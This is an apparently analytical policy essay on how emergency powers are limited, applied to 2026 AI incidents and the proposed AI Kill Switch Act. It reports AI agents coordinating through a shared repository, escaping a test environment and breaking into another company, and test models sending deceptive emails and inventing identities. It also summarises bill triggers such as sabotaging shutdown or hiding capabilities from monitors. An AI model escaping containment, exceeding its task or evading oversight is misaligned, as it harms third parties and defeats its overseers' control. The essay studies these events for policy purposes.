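Strict rules for one kind of emergency power may push governments toward another. South Africa's 1996 constitution lets the National Assembly extend a state of emergency once by a simple majority and requires 60% for any later extension. In March 2020 the government instead declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute. A minister could extend it every month without a vote, and it lasted just over two years. Spain's government had also used a weaker kind of emergency for its lockdown.

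### Sunset clauses

Legislatures have used sunset clauses much more often, with mixed results. Britain passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act within days of the Birmingham pub bombings of 1974, and Parliament kept renewing or re-enacting it until a permanent law replaced it in 2000. Most of the Patriot Act's expiring provisions and France's anti-terrorism powers also became permanent, but most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act did expire. Routine renewal was more common than expiry in these four cases, but a few famous laws can't reliably show how often it happens in general.

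Most of the laws that lapsed dealt with a danger that visibly ended. Nobody can announce that terrorism is over, so a legislator who lets a terrorism power expire risks being blamed for the next attack.

A deadline can still give critics some leverage, though little if they lack the facts. Before the House of Commons voted to keep the Coronavirus Act in September 2020, rebels in the governing party won a promise of votes on future national restrictions where possible. The renewal then passed by 330 to 24. In the United States, the power behind the bulk collection of telephone records expired on June 1, 2015, and the next day Congress agreed to end bulk collection in exchange for restoring the rest. But Congress had renewed the same power in 2010 and 2011, when the public did not know how the government was using it.

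### The National Emergencies Act

The American law of 1976 shows how well-meant limits can fail. In 1973 a Senate committee found four outdated emergencies still in force, as Little recounts for the History channel's website. The oldest was Franklin Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933. The National Emergencies Act ended the powers that flowed from them and set up three checks on new ones:

- an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it
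- both houses of Congress can end it at any time by simple majorities
- each house must consider every six months whether to end it

The second check, which let Congress end an emergency by a resolution that did not need the president's signature, was the first to fail. The Supreme Court ruled such resolutions unconstitutional in a 1983 immigration case. The president can now veto an attempt to end an emergency, and Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to override him. Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, calls this threshold effectively insurmountable. Congress voted twice to end the 2019 border emergency, and Trump vetoed the resolution both times, as POGO's *Reforming the National Emergencies Act* records. The first time, the House fell 38 votes short of overriding him. American law lets 34 of 100 senators keep an emergency going for as long as the president likes, whereas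 21 could end an old emergency under Ackerman's rule.

The yearly deadline for renewing national emergencies failed because the president alone decides on renewal. Brennan Center for Justice's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists about 90 declarations since 1976. About 45 were in force in late June 2026, up from 32 in February 2019, though the status of a few is unclear. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* puts the number at 48. Congress has ended only one emergency on the list, the one for Covid-19. Another expired in 2013 because nobody renewed it, but President Obama had already declared a replacement. Four others have no recorded renewal or end, so by law they should have lapsed. An emergency over Iran lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal came late, and the president then renewed it.

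In September 2026 Trump renewed the emergency that George W. Bush had declared three days after the September 11 attacks. Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* adds that earlier reports found no evidence that Congress had properly carried out its six-monthly reviews. It quotes Julie Myers Wood, a former Treasury official, on the sanctions powers that also date from September 2001: "No one decided the framework should be permanent and designed it accordingly."

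The number of emergencies overstates the damage, because most of them only let the president freeze assets or block trade with foreigners. The more worrying change is in domestic policy. By Diamond's count, Trump issued roughly as many emergency orders outside the main sanctions law in the first year of his second term as any earlier president this century did in four or eight years. The count is crude, since it includes any order or proclamation containing the word "emergency". But the energy emergency supports Diamond's suspicion that some declarations are pretexts. Trump declared it over insufficient supply, and agencies used it to keep coal plants open and shorten environmental reviews, while the administration obstructed wind farms that would have added supply.

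### Court review and the tariff ruling

Courts have a poor record of checking governments in frightening emergencies. The US Supreme Court accepted the wartime camps for Japanese Americans, and India's Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that detainees could not challenge their detention. Ackerman and other legal scholars cite such rulings as a reason not to rely on judges. The US Supreme Court did condemn the military trial of a civilian during the Civil War, but only in 1866, a year after the war ended.

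On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 does not authorise tariffs. President Trump had imposed tariffs under the act after declaring emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits (Hickey 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump’s Emergency Power Tariffs*). Justices Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito dissented (National Agricultural Law Center, *Supreme Court Vacates IEEPA Tariffs*). That same day, Trump signed an order ending the tariffs.

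The ruling was a real but partial restraint. It came about a year after the first tariffs and concerned the scope of the power, not whether an emergency existed. In March, Trump renewed the emergency over trade deficits. American courts often leave it to politicians to decide whether there is an emergency. Diamond notes that nearly 100 statutory powers require only a declaration, which leaves judges little to review. Trump's declaration of an energy emergency unlocked one that removes limits on the president's power to direct investment in American industry.

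Tariffs also did not frighten people the way a war or an attack does, so the ruling is weak evidence about how the same judges would rule after a catastrophe. Diamond wants courts to look harder for pretexts. Posner and Vermeule would reply that judges know less than the president, an argument that is more convincing for a secret terrorist plot than for the electricity supply.

The law professors Ilya Somin and Joshua Braver prefer to change the statutes. According to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026), their proposals include short deadlines, approval by Congress and closer review by judges. If approval were required, an emergency would end rather than continue when Congress did nothing. This would also avoid the problem of 1983, because Congress would extend the emergency by passing an ordinary law.

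### Limits on governors after 2020

Several American states have already reversed the default. Pennsylvania's voters amended their constitution in May 2021 so that a governor's emergency ends after 21 days unless the legislature extends it. The legislature can also end an emergency without the governor's signature, and it ended the Covid-19 emergency within a month of the vote. The new rule soon stopped the routine renewal of an emergency over opioid addiction. The governor had renewed it every 90 days since early 2018, but it lapsed that August when legislators declined to extend it.

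The short limit has not prevented quick action. When a section of a major motorway in Philadelphia collapsed in June 2023, the governor declared an emergency and the state reopened the road in under two weeks. But no new pandemic has yet tested the rule, and Schwab's complaint that states have overcorrected is mainly about pandemics.

In October 2020, Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law because it let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely. Within days, the state health department reissued many of the same restrictions under public health law. Michigan's government, like South Africa's, had another statute it could use.

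Legislatures in Kentucky and Ohio also passed limits on emergency powers. Frazier, whose essay for the Cato Institute proposes similar limits for AI emergencies, calls the reforms after 2020 reactive and unnecessarily partisan. "Partisan" fits Kentucky, where a Republican legislature overrode a Democratic governor, better than Ohio, where Republicans overrode a Republican governor. The reforms were reactive, but they reduced executive power, contrary to the claim that crises make states authoritarian.

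### Which features the evidence favours

No feature has strong support, because nobody can assign constitutions to countries at random.

| Design feature | Support | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An emergency ends unless the legislature votes to extend it | Moderate | Pennsylvania compared with the federal government, though France's parliament always voted yes |
| The government cannot close or dissolve the legislature | Moderate | South Korea's vote in 2024 and Lesotho's court ruling in 2020 |
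| Independent courts can strike down particular measures | Moderate | Peltz's statistics and the tariff ruling, though courts are slow and defer when people are afraid |
| The same limits cover substitute powers in ordinary law | Moderate, from cases only | Michigan, South Africa and Spain |
| The government can suspend few rights | Weak to moderate | The study of natural disasters, which mostly compares different countries |
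| The law lists only a few grounds for an emergency | Weak | The studies of unlawful emergencies |
| Each extension needs a larger majority | Weak | Sound reasoning, but almost no country has tried it |
| A second chamber must approve the declaration | None so far | Bjørnskov and colleagues linked it to more unlawful emergencies |

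## AI before and after the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, news came out that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into a company's computers although nobody had told them to attack it. Several bills followed in the United States Congress that would allow an AI system to be shut down in an emergency. Members of Congress now face the same questions about triggers, time limits and review as the drafters of emergency constitutions. The case is unfinished, and assessments of how governments handled it could change within months.

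### Rules made before the break-in

Governments already had rules for AI by then, though most of them only required companies to disclose information. California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers the most powerful models, called frontier models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Developers must publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents and protect employees who warn of dangers. Violations carry fines of up to $1 million, according to Mondaq's *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Law Update*. Brookings calls California a test bed that chose disclosure over limits on what models can do.

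New York adopted a similar law in December 2025. Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, ten days before the break-in became public, with a bill that its House had passed unanimously and OpenAI had endorsed. The law requires developers to report a critical incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if it puts somebody in imminent danger of death or serious injury, and the largest developers to undergo yearly audits by independent third parties (Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026)). But it did not yet apply in July, because it takes effect in January 2027 and the audits start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)).

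The federal government tried to limit state regulation of AI during this period. In December 2025 President Trump ordered that a task force be created to challenge state AI laws that were not "minimally burdensome". States kept passing AI laws anyway, and Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 new ones in 29 states by July 1. The three frontier laws also leave room for Congress to act, because a developer can meet some of the state duties by complying with an equivalent federal standard, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026).

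The European Union had gone further. Its AI Act of 2024 sets stricter duties for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. On August 2, 2026, about two weeks after the break-in became public, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The law had set that date two years earlier, so the break-in did not prompt the new power. The duties apply to models on the European market, but it is less clear what they require for a model that a company is still testing.

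The White House preferred a voluntary scheme. In late May 2026 it invited AI executives to watch Trump sign an order on advanced AI, then cancelled the ceremony after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House adviser David Sacks lobbied against the draft overnight. Trump signed a revised order on June 2. The main change was that the government would have up to 30 days to examine a new model instead of 90 (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

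The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to carry out computer attacks. A developer may then give officials access to such a model before releasing it to other trusted partners. Section 3(c) provides that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new AI models. Read literally, this limits only what officials may do under that section, not their powers under other laws.

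Officials used one of those other powers the same month. Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's model Fable 5, and the Commerce Department responded with export controls on Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5. The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everybody until the department lifted the controls later in June, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) recounts. In effect, a government department had switched off a commercial AI product for all its users without a new law, a vote or a declared emergency. Existing trade law gave officials broad power, as health statutes had given governors and ministers in 2020.

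### What the agents did

OpenAI was measuring how well its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, could attack computer systems. It had reduced their usual refusals to help with hacking to see their full ability. In early May, agents that could not complete their tasks began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. This grew into a kind of message board, where they shared partial methods of attack and handed each other work, as OpenAI's researchers told a conference in Las Vegas (Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). Models eventually escaped the test environment and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to get into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to Anadolu Agency.

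Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI system had carried out the intrusion from end to end. The company did not know whose system it was and had reported the matter to law enforcement. Five days later, OpenAI identified its own models as the source (The Record) and called the episode an "unprecedented cyber incident" (OpenAI). The intrusion reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026).

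Anthropic and Meta each soon disclosed that one of their models had breached another company's systems during safety testing. In Meta's case, an outside testing firm had misconfigured the test and given the model internet access by mistake. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that two models it was testing had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The actions included inventing identities on a site for programmers and sending deceptive emails. The count makes the problem look more widespread than it was, because the institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off important safeguards, and it traced all 19 actions to a few connected behaviours.

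None of these accounts mentions a death or an injury. The summer's incidents were closer to a near miss than to a disaster, and they happened during tests of what the models could do.

### The response from July to December

| Date in 2026 | Step | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|
| July 23 | Two House members introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | In committee, without a vote |
| July | Six House members introduce the FRONTIER Act, a broader bill | No vote; one sponsor wants to change its clause on state laws |
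| August 4 | AI companies agree to the voluntary review scheme ordered in June | Agreed, but the government has not published it |
| September | Britain rejects a power to shut down AI systems | In October the government promised to explore stronger measures |
| September 16 | Senator John Kennedy tries to pass the AI Emergency Button Act quickly | Blocked by one senator |
| September 29 | Six companies sign a White House accord | Voluntary and unenforceable |
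| October 4 | Trump announces a "Super Intelligence Force" of officials | Report due around February 1, 2027 |
| November 16 | California sues OpenAI | At an early stage |

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's admission. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* reports concerns that the bill is a "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident". The timing fits that description, but the pages of the bill on Lieu's website are dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. The FRONTIER Act also grew out of a June draft. Both bills fit Kingdon's account of policy windows.

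The June order's 60-day deadline did more to bring about the August agreement than the break-in did. Nolan reports that the scheme covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk, but that nobody has clearly defined either term. It seems to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most. One reported provision would limit a company's own employees' access to the model during the review, which is relevant to the summer's incidents because the break-in involved an unreleased model in internal use.

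Alarm peaked in September, when a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone. On September 12, Dario Amodei called for slower development, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed. Two days later, Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). The House had one week left before its break for the midterm elections. In the Senate, Kennedy asked for unanimous consent to advance his bill, a request that any one senator can block. Rand Paul blocked it, asking whether doctors would need a kill switch for software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks instead (News, *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Kennedy answered that another study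 would only cause delay.

Britain's government turned down a shutdown power that month, LBC reported, but ministers can already make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. The act covers events that threaten serious damage to human welfare, which could include an AI disaster. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can then make new ones. During the pandemic, ministers instead used a public health law with looser limits, and they might well look for a law with looser limits again.

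On September 29, executives of six AI companies signed a one-page accord at the White House. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee for oversight (Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026)). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would "police themselves". Musk said they would be "grading each other's homework", which he thought better than each company grading its own (Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026)). The same day, Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026)), but the order added no safety rule.

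California's lawsuit is the only step in the table that could soon penalize anyone for the break-in. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A court will hear both sides before ruling, a process that is slower than an executive order and much harder to abuse.

### How the AI Kill Switch Act would work

Lieu's bill would require companies to keep the technical ability to stop or restrict their models. The secretary of homeland security, acting through the federal cybersecurity agency, could order companies to use it, but the bill would not let officials stop or restrict the models directly.

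The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing at cloud prices. A company is covered if it runs such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Taken literally, the last condition would exempt a model in its first year on sale, because the company earned nothing from it the year before. The secretary must update the definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after. Officials could use these updates to close the gap, but they could also widen the law's reach without asking Congress.

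The secretary could issue an order after finding that any one of four kinds of incident had occurred outside structured testing:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a system down
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- a system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
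- a loss of control, meaning that a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

Examples of the last kind include a system that changes its own safety restrictions or obtains its own weights (the trained numbers that make up a model). Only the second kind requires harm. The others could cover minor events, since AI models fairly often do something slightly different from what their makers wanted.

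The order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. Under the bill, the secretary must consider rules based on a scale of measures, from slowing a model or disabling one of its abilities to suspending it or shutting it down. A company might also have to move customers to an earlier version or a backup system, and officials must weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users as far as it can, and confirm that it has complied. Inspectors then check that it has, and the secretary reports to Congress, though the bill sets no deadline.

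A company could be fined $2 million a day for breaking the general rules and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. At the higher rate, a company with the minimum revenue of $500 million would lose a year's revenue in 25 days. For a company with revenue of $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, the fine would be about 15% of revenue, which a stubborn management might choose to pay for a while.

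A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order. The order stays in force meanwhile, and the request is denied if the secretary does not answer within five days. The company also has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order.

It is doubtful whether the AI kill switch bill would have applied to the Hugging Face break-in. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the break-in began inside a test and that one of the models was not yet on sale. The government could argue that the bill's exemption for red-teaming, or adversarial testing, no longer applied once the agents had left the test environment, because the bill defines red-teaming as something that happens "in a controlled environment". But the exemption also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. Since the break-in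 inspired the bill, the text should at least be clear about whether it covers such a case.

### Limits on the power to shut down

The studies of emergency law give moderate or weak support to several design features, and the bill has some of them.

| Feature | In the AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|
| A measure ends unless the legislature extends it | No; an order has no end date and needs no vote |
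| Independent courts can strike down a measure | Yes, but the order applies in the meantime |
| The same limits cover substitute powers | No; officials could still use export controls |
| The government can suspend few rights | Mostly; it could restrict AI services, but not movement or assembly |
| The law lists only a few grounds | Four, but two are loose |

The bill's worst fault is its lack of a time limit, which is also the easiest to fix. A vote in Congress works better for a general emergency than for an order against one company, because a legislature deciding the fate of a named firm would be acting rather like a court. It might be better for an order to lapse after two weeks unless a judge extends it. The bill also fails one of Rossiter's tests, because the same official decides that there is an incident, issues the order and hears the first appeal.

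One underexamined provision of the bill would require companies to be able to suspend any account or user that they or the secretary identify as likely to break the law or the service's own terms. An emergency order could call for such suspensions, so after a covered incident an official could try to have particular people cut off from a service that many of them use for work and news. The order would still have to be proportionate, and a court could review it. But the government does not need to target particular users to stop a dangerous AI system, and the sponsors could drop the provision without weakening the rest of the bill.

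Adam Thierer, of the R Street Institute, objects to the whole idea. He told Reason that the system in the Hugging Face case "was directed to do something, and then did it". He is partly right. OpenAI had asked the models to find and exploit weaknesses, but nobody had asked them to do it to another company. He also doubts that the government could act quickly enough to stop an intrusion, and the bill's terms give that doubt some support. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, compared with 72 hours in Illinois, and the secretary would have to consult two other parts of the government before issuing an order. An attack that lasts a weekend would be over before the government learned of it. The power would be more useful against a danger that continues for weeks, such as a model that criminals keep using.

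Thierer also expects the law to lead firms to do only the legal minimum, when they might otherwise have competed on safety, and he notes that American law does not govern Chinese systems. He considers a kill switch for any communications technology "extraordinarily dangerous" if somebody abuses it. A 2010 proposal for an emergency switch over the internet failed partly because critics had a similar worry, that it would threaten free speech.

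Frazier's essay for the Cato Institute is about governors, but its tests also apply to a federal secretary. He wants an independent technical body to confirm the facts before anyone claims emergency powers over AI, so public anxiety or a company's own warning would not be enough. Under Lieu's bill, the secretary would make the finding alone. Frazier also wants a declaration to lapse unless legislators approve it within a short period, such as 14 days, and he wants the law to exclude the most sweeping powers, such as seizing property.

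In Lawfare, Klaassen and Frazier write that it is still "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what would be shut off and when that would be justified. The bills disagree on who would decide. Kennedy's would leave the decision to the companies. Lieu's would give it to the homeland security secretary, and the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The commerce secretary could act before any harm, while Lieu's bill requires an incident first. Kennedy's version is the hardest for a government to abuse, but it relies on a company to switch off its own product when that would be most expensive.

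The sponsors argue that without a law nobody can be sure a shutdown is possible. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, says no existing law guarantees that the companies can turn off a system that is out of control. Lieu wants the government to have "clear authority and process" for shutting down such a system. In August he argued that the continuing hacks made the bill urgent because advanced closed models were already attacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026)).

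The June export controls are better evidence for the sponsors than the break-in. The Commerce Department wanted to deal with one flaw in a model's safeguards, but it used a power designed to control foreign trade and ended up cutting off every user. Under a law like Lieu's, officials could have asked Anthropic to disable one ability, and Anthropic could have challenged them in court under a known procedure. When a government will act in a crisis anyway, a narrow power created in advance may be milder than the old powers it would otherwise stretch. That argument works only if Congress also limits the old powers, because otherwise officials will use whichever is easier.

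Lieu hopes to pass the bill before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. If he fails, somebody will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, when he will be a leader of the new Democratic majority in the House. The broader bill, the FRONTIER Act, may take longer because of a dispute over state laws. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. Its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed in November that stricter state laws should survive. Lieu also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

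### Planning for a crisis nobody has predicted

Even a well-made shutdown power would deal with only some AI emergencies. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, which appeared in August 2026, applies to AI a method that soldiers and emergency managers have used for years. Planners imagine several very different crises, list the tasks each would require, and look for those that recur. They then compare these tasks with what agencies can do today and spend money on the biggest gaps. The American government used this method after September 11 to prepare for disasters without having to guess which would happen. It drew up 15 scenarios, from a nuclear explosion to a cyberattack, and derived from them a list of 37 abilities, such as emergency communications and mass medical care.

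A simplified version for AI might look like this.

| Ability | Agents attack other firms | Thieves steal a model | AI helps someone make a pathogen | A widely used model fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the event and trace its source | Useful | Useful | Useful | Useful |
| Reach the right person at the company at any hour | Useful | Useful | Useful | Useful |
| Order a model to stop | Useful | Useless once a copy is out | Useful only early | Useless |
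| Move hospitals and banks to a backup | Sometimes useful | Rarely useful | Rarely useful | Useful |

Congress has focused mostly on the order to stop, but such an order helps in fewer of these cases than good tracing or a current list of phone numbers.

The drawback of this method is that general abilities fit any one crisis less well than a detailed plan would. Suppose, with invented figures, that a detailed plan for one kind of crisis would prevent 80% of the harm from it and none of the harm from other kinds, while general abilities would prevent 40% of the harm from any kind. If the four kinds in the table are equally likely and equally harmful, the detailed plan prevents 20% of the expected harm and the general abilities prevent 40%. The detailed plan is better only if its crisis has more than a 50% chance of being the one that comes. Britain prepared in detail for an influenza pandemic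 and then faced a coronavirus one. Listed abilities still have to be built, though, and Britain had also not carried out most of the recommendations from its pandemic exercise.

Companies have a related problem, which researchers call a coordination gap. Their safety policies explain in some detail how they will test a model and what safeguards it needs before release. They give much less detail on whom the company will warn if those safeguards fail, how quickly, and which rival or agency will help. Each company would pay the full cost of preparing for such failures, while much of the benefit would go to others, so they all do too little. For five days in July, a victim publicly did not know who had attacked it. The attacker was another well-known AI company, whose staff could have answered a call the same day if they had known what their agents were doing.

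The September accord does little about this. Its four layers of control all concern how a company oversees itself, though the signatories did agree to meet regularly and set standards. That cooperation carries some legal risk, since customers have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development. The June order helps somewhat more, because it set up a clearinghouse through which companies, operators of critical infrastructure and the government can share software flaws and coordinate repairs. This would help fix the flaws that agents use to break into systems, but it would not help identify whose agents they are.

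Governments could also prepare international agreements in advance. Chatham House's proposal for "off-the-shelf" agreements has a good precedent in the nuclear conventions that followed Chernobyl. In the two years before the explosion, the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on reporting accidents and on mutual assistance, and negotiators turned these into two treaties within five months of the disaster. An AI equivalent might oblige a government to warn others when a system under its jurisdiction attacks computers abroad, hand over specified information, and name an office that answers at any hour. Rivals would have to concede much less than under a ban on powerful models, which would need inspectors inside data centres and therefore much more state power. The agreement would need regular review, since a text written around the break-ins of 2026 could miss the next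 kind of accident.

This sort of preparation has already helped once, when the companies that found weaknesses in current encryption in December could point to replacement standards. Preparations for an AI system escaping from its owner are less complete.

### Planned, improvised or authoritarian

The response to the incidents has combined measures already under way with improvised ones. The state laws, the European powers and the August review scheme were all in progress before the break-in became known, and even the Kill Switch Act was in draft. The September accord, the task force and the order about names look much more improvised. The June export controls were improvised too, although they came before the main shock. Congress has passed nothing, so the break-in has given the federal government no more legal power over AI companies than it had on July 15.

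The response was not authoritarian. The export controls were coercive and affected users who had done nothing wrong, but they ended within weeks. The midterm elections took place in November, and the president's party lost the House. Polls showed that the public was frightened, but the president called the fear a hoax and let companies supervise themselves. That may be a serious safety mistake, but it is nearly the opposite of what theories of crisis government predict.

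Secrecy is the better reason for concern. The tests that decide which models the government examines are classified, and only officials and the companies know the full terms agreed in August. Trahan argues that the work belongs in a civilian agency, where people can see and question it. A government that reviews models under unpublished rules could favour friendly companies, and outsiders would struggle to detect it. But the June order created most of this secrecy, so it can't be blamed on the shock.

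These events are also little evidence of how a government would behave after a real catastrophe. The known harm at Hugging Face was some stolen data and credentials, the bill's trigger is 10 deaths, and Bostrom's definition of devastation would mean more than a billion deaths. Disasters the size of September 11, which led to the Patriot Act, fall between those extremes. If AI caused one of those tomorrow, the president could use trade controls, the National Emergencies Act and a secret review scheme, and governors could use statutes written for floods, but none of these powers has a limit designed for AI.
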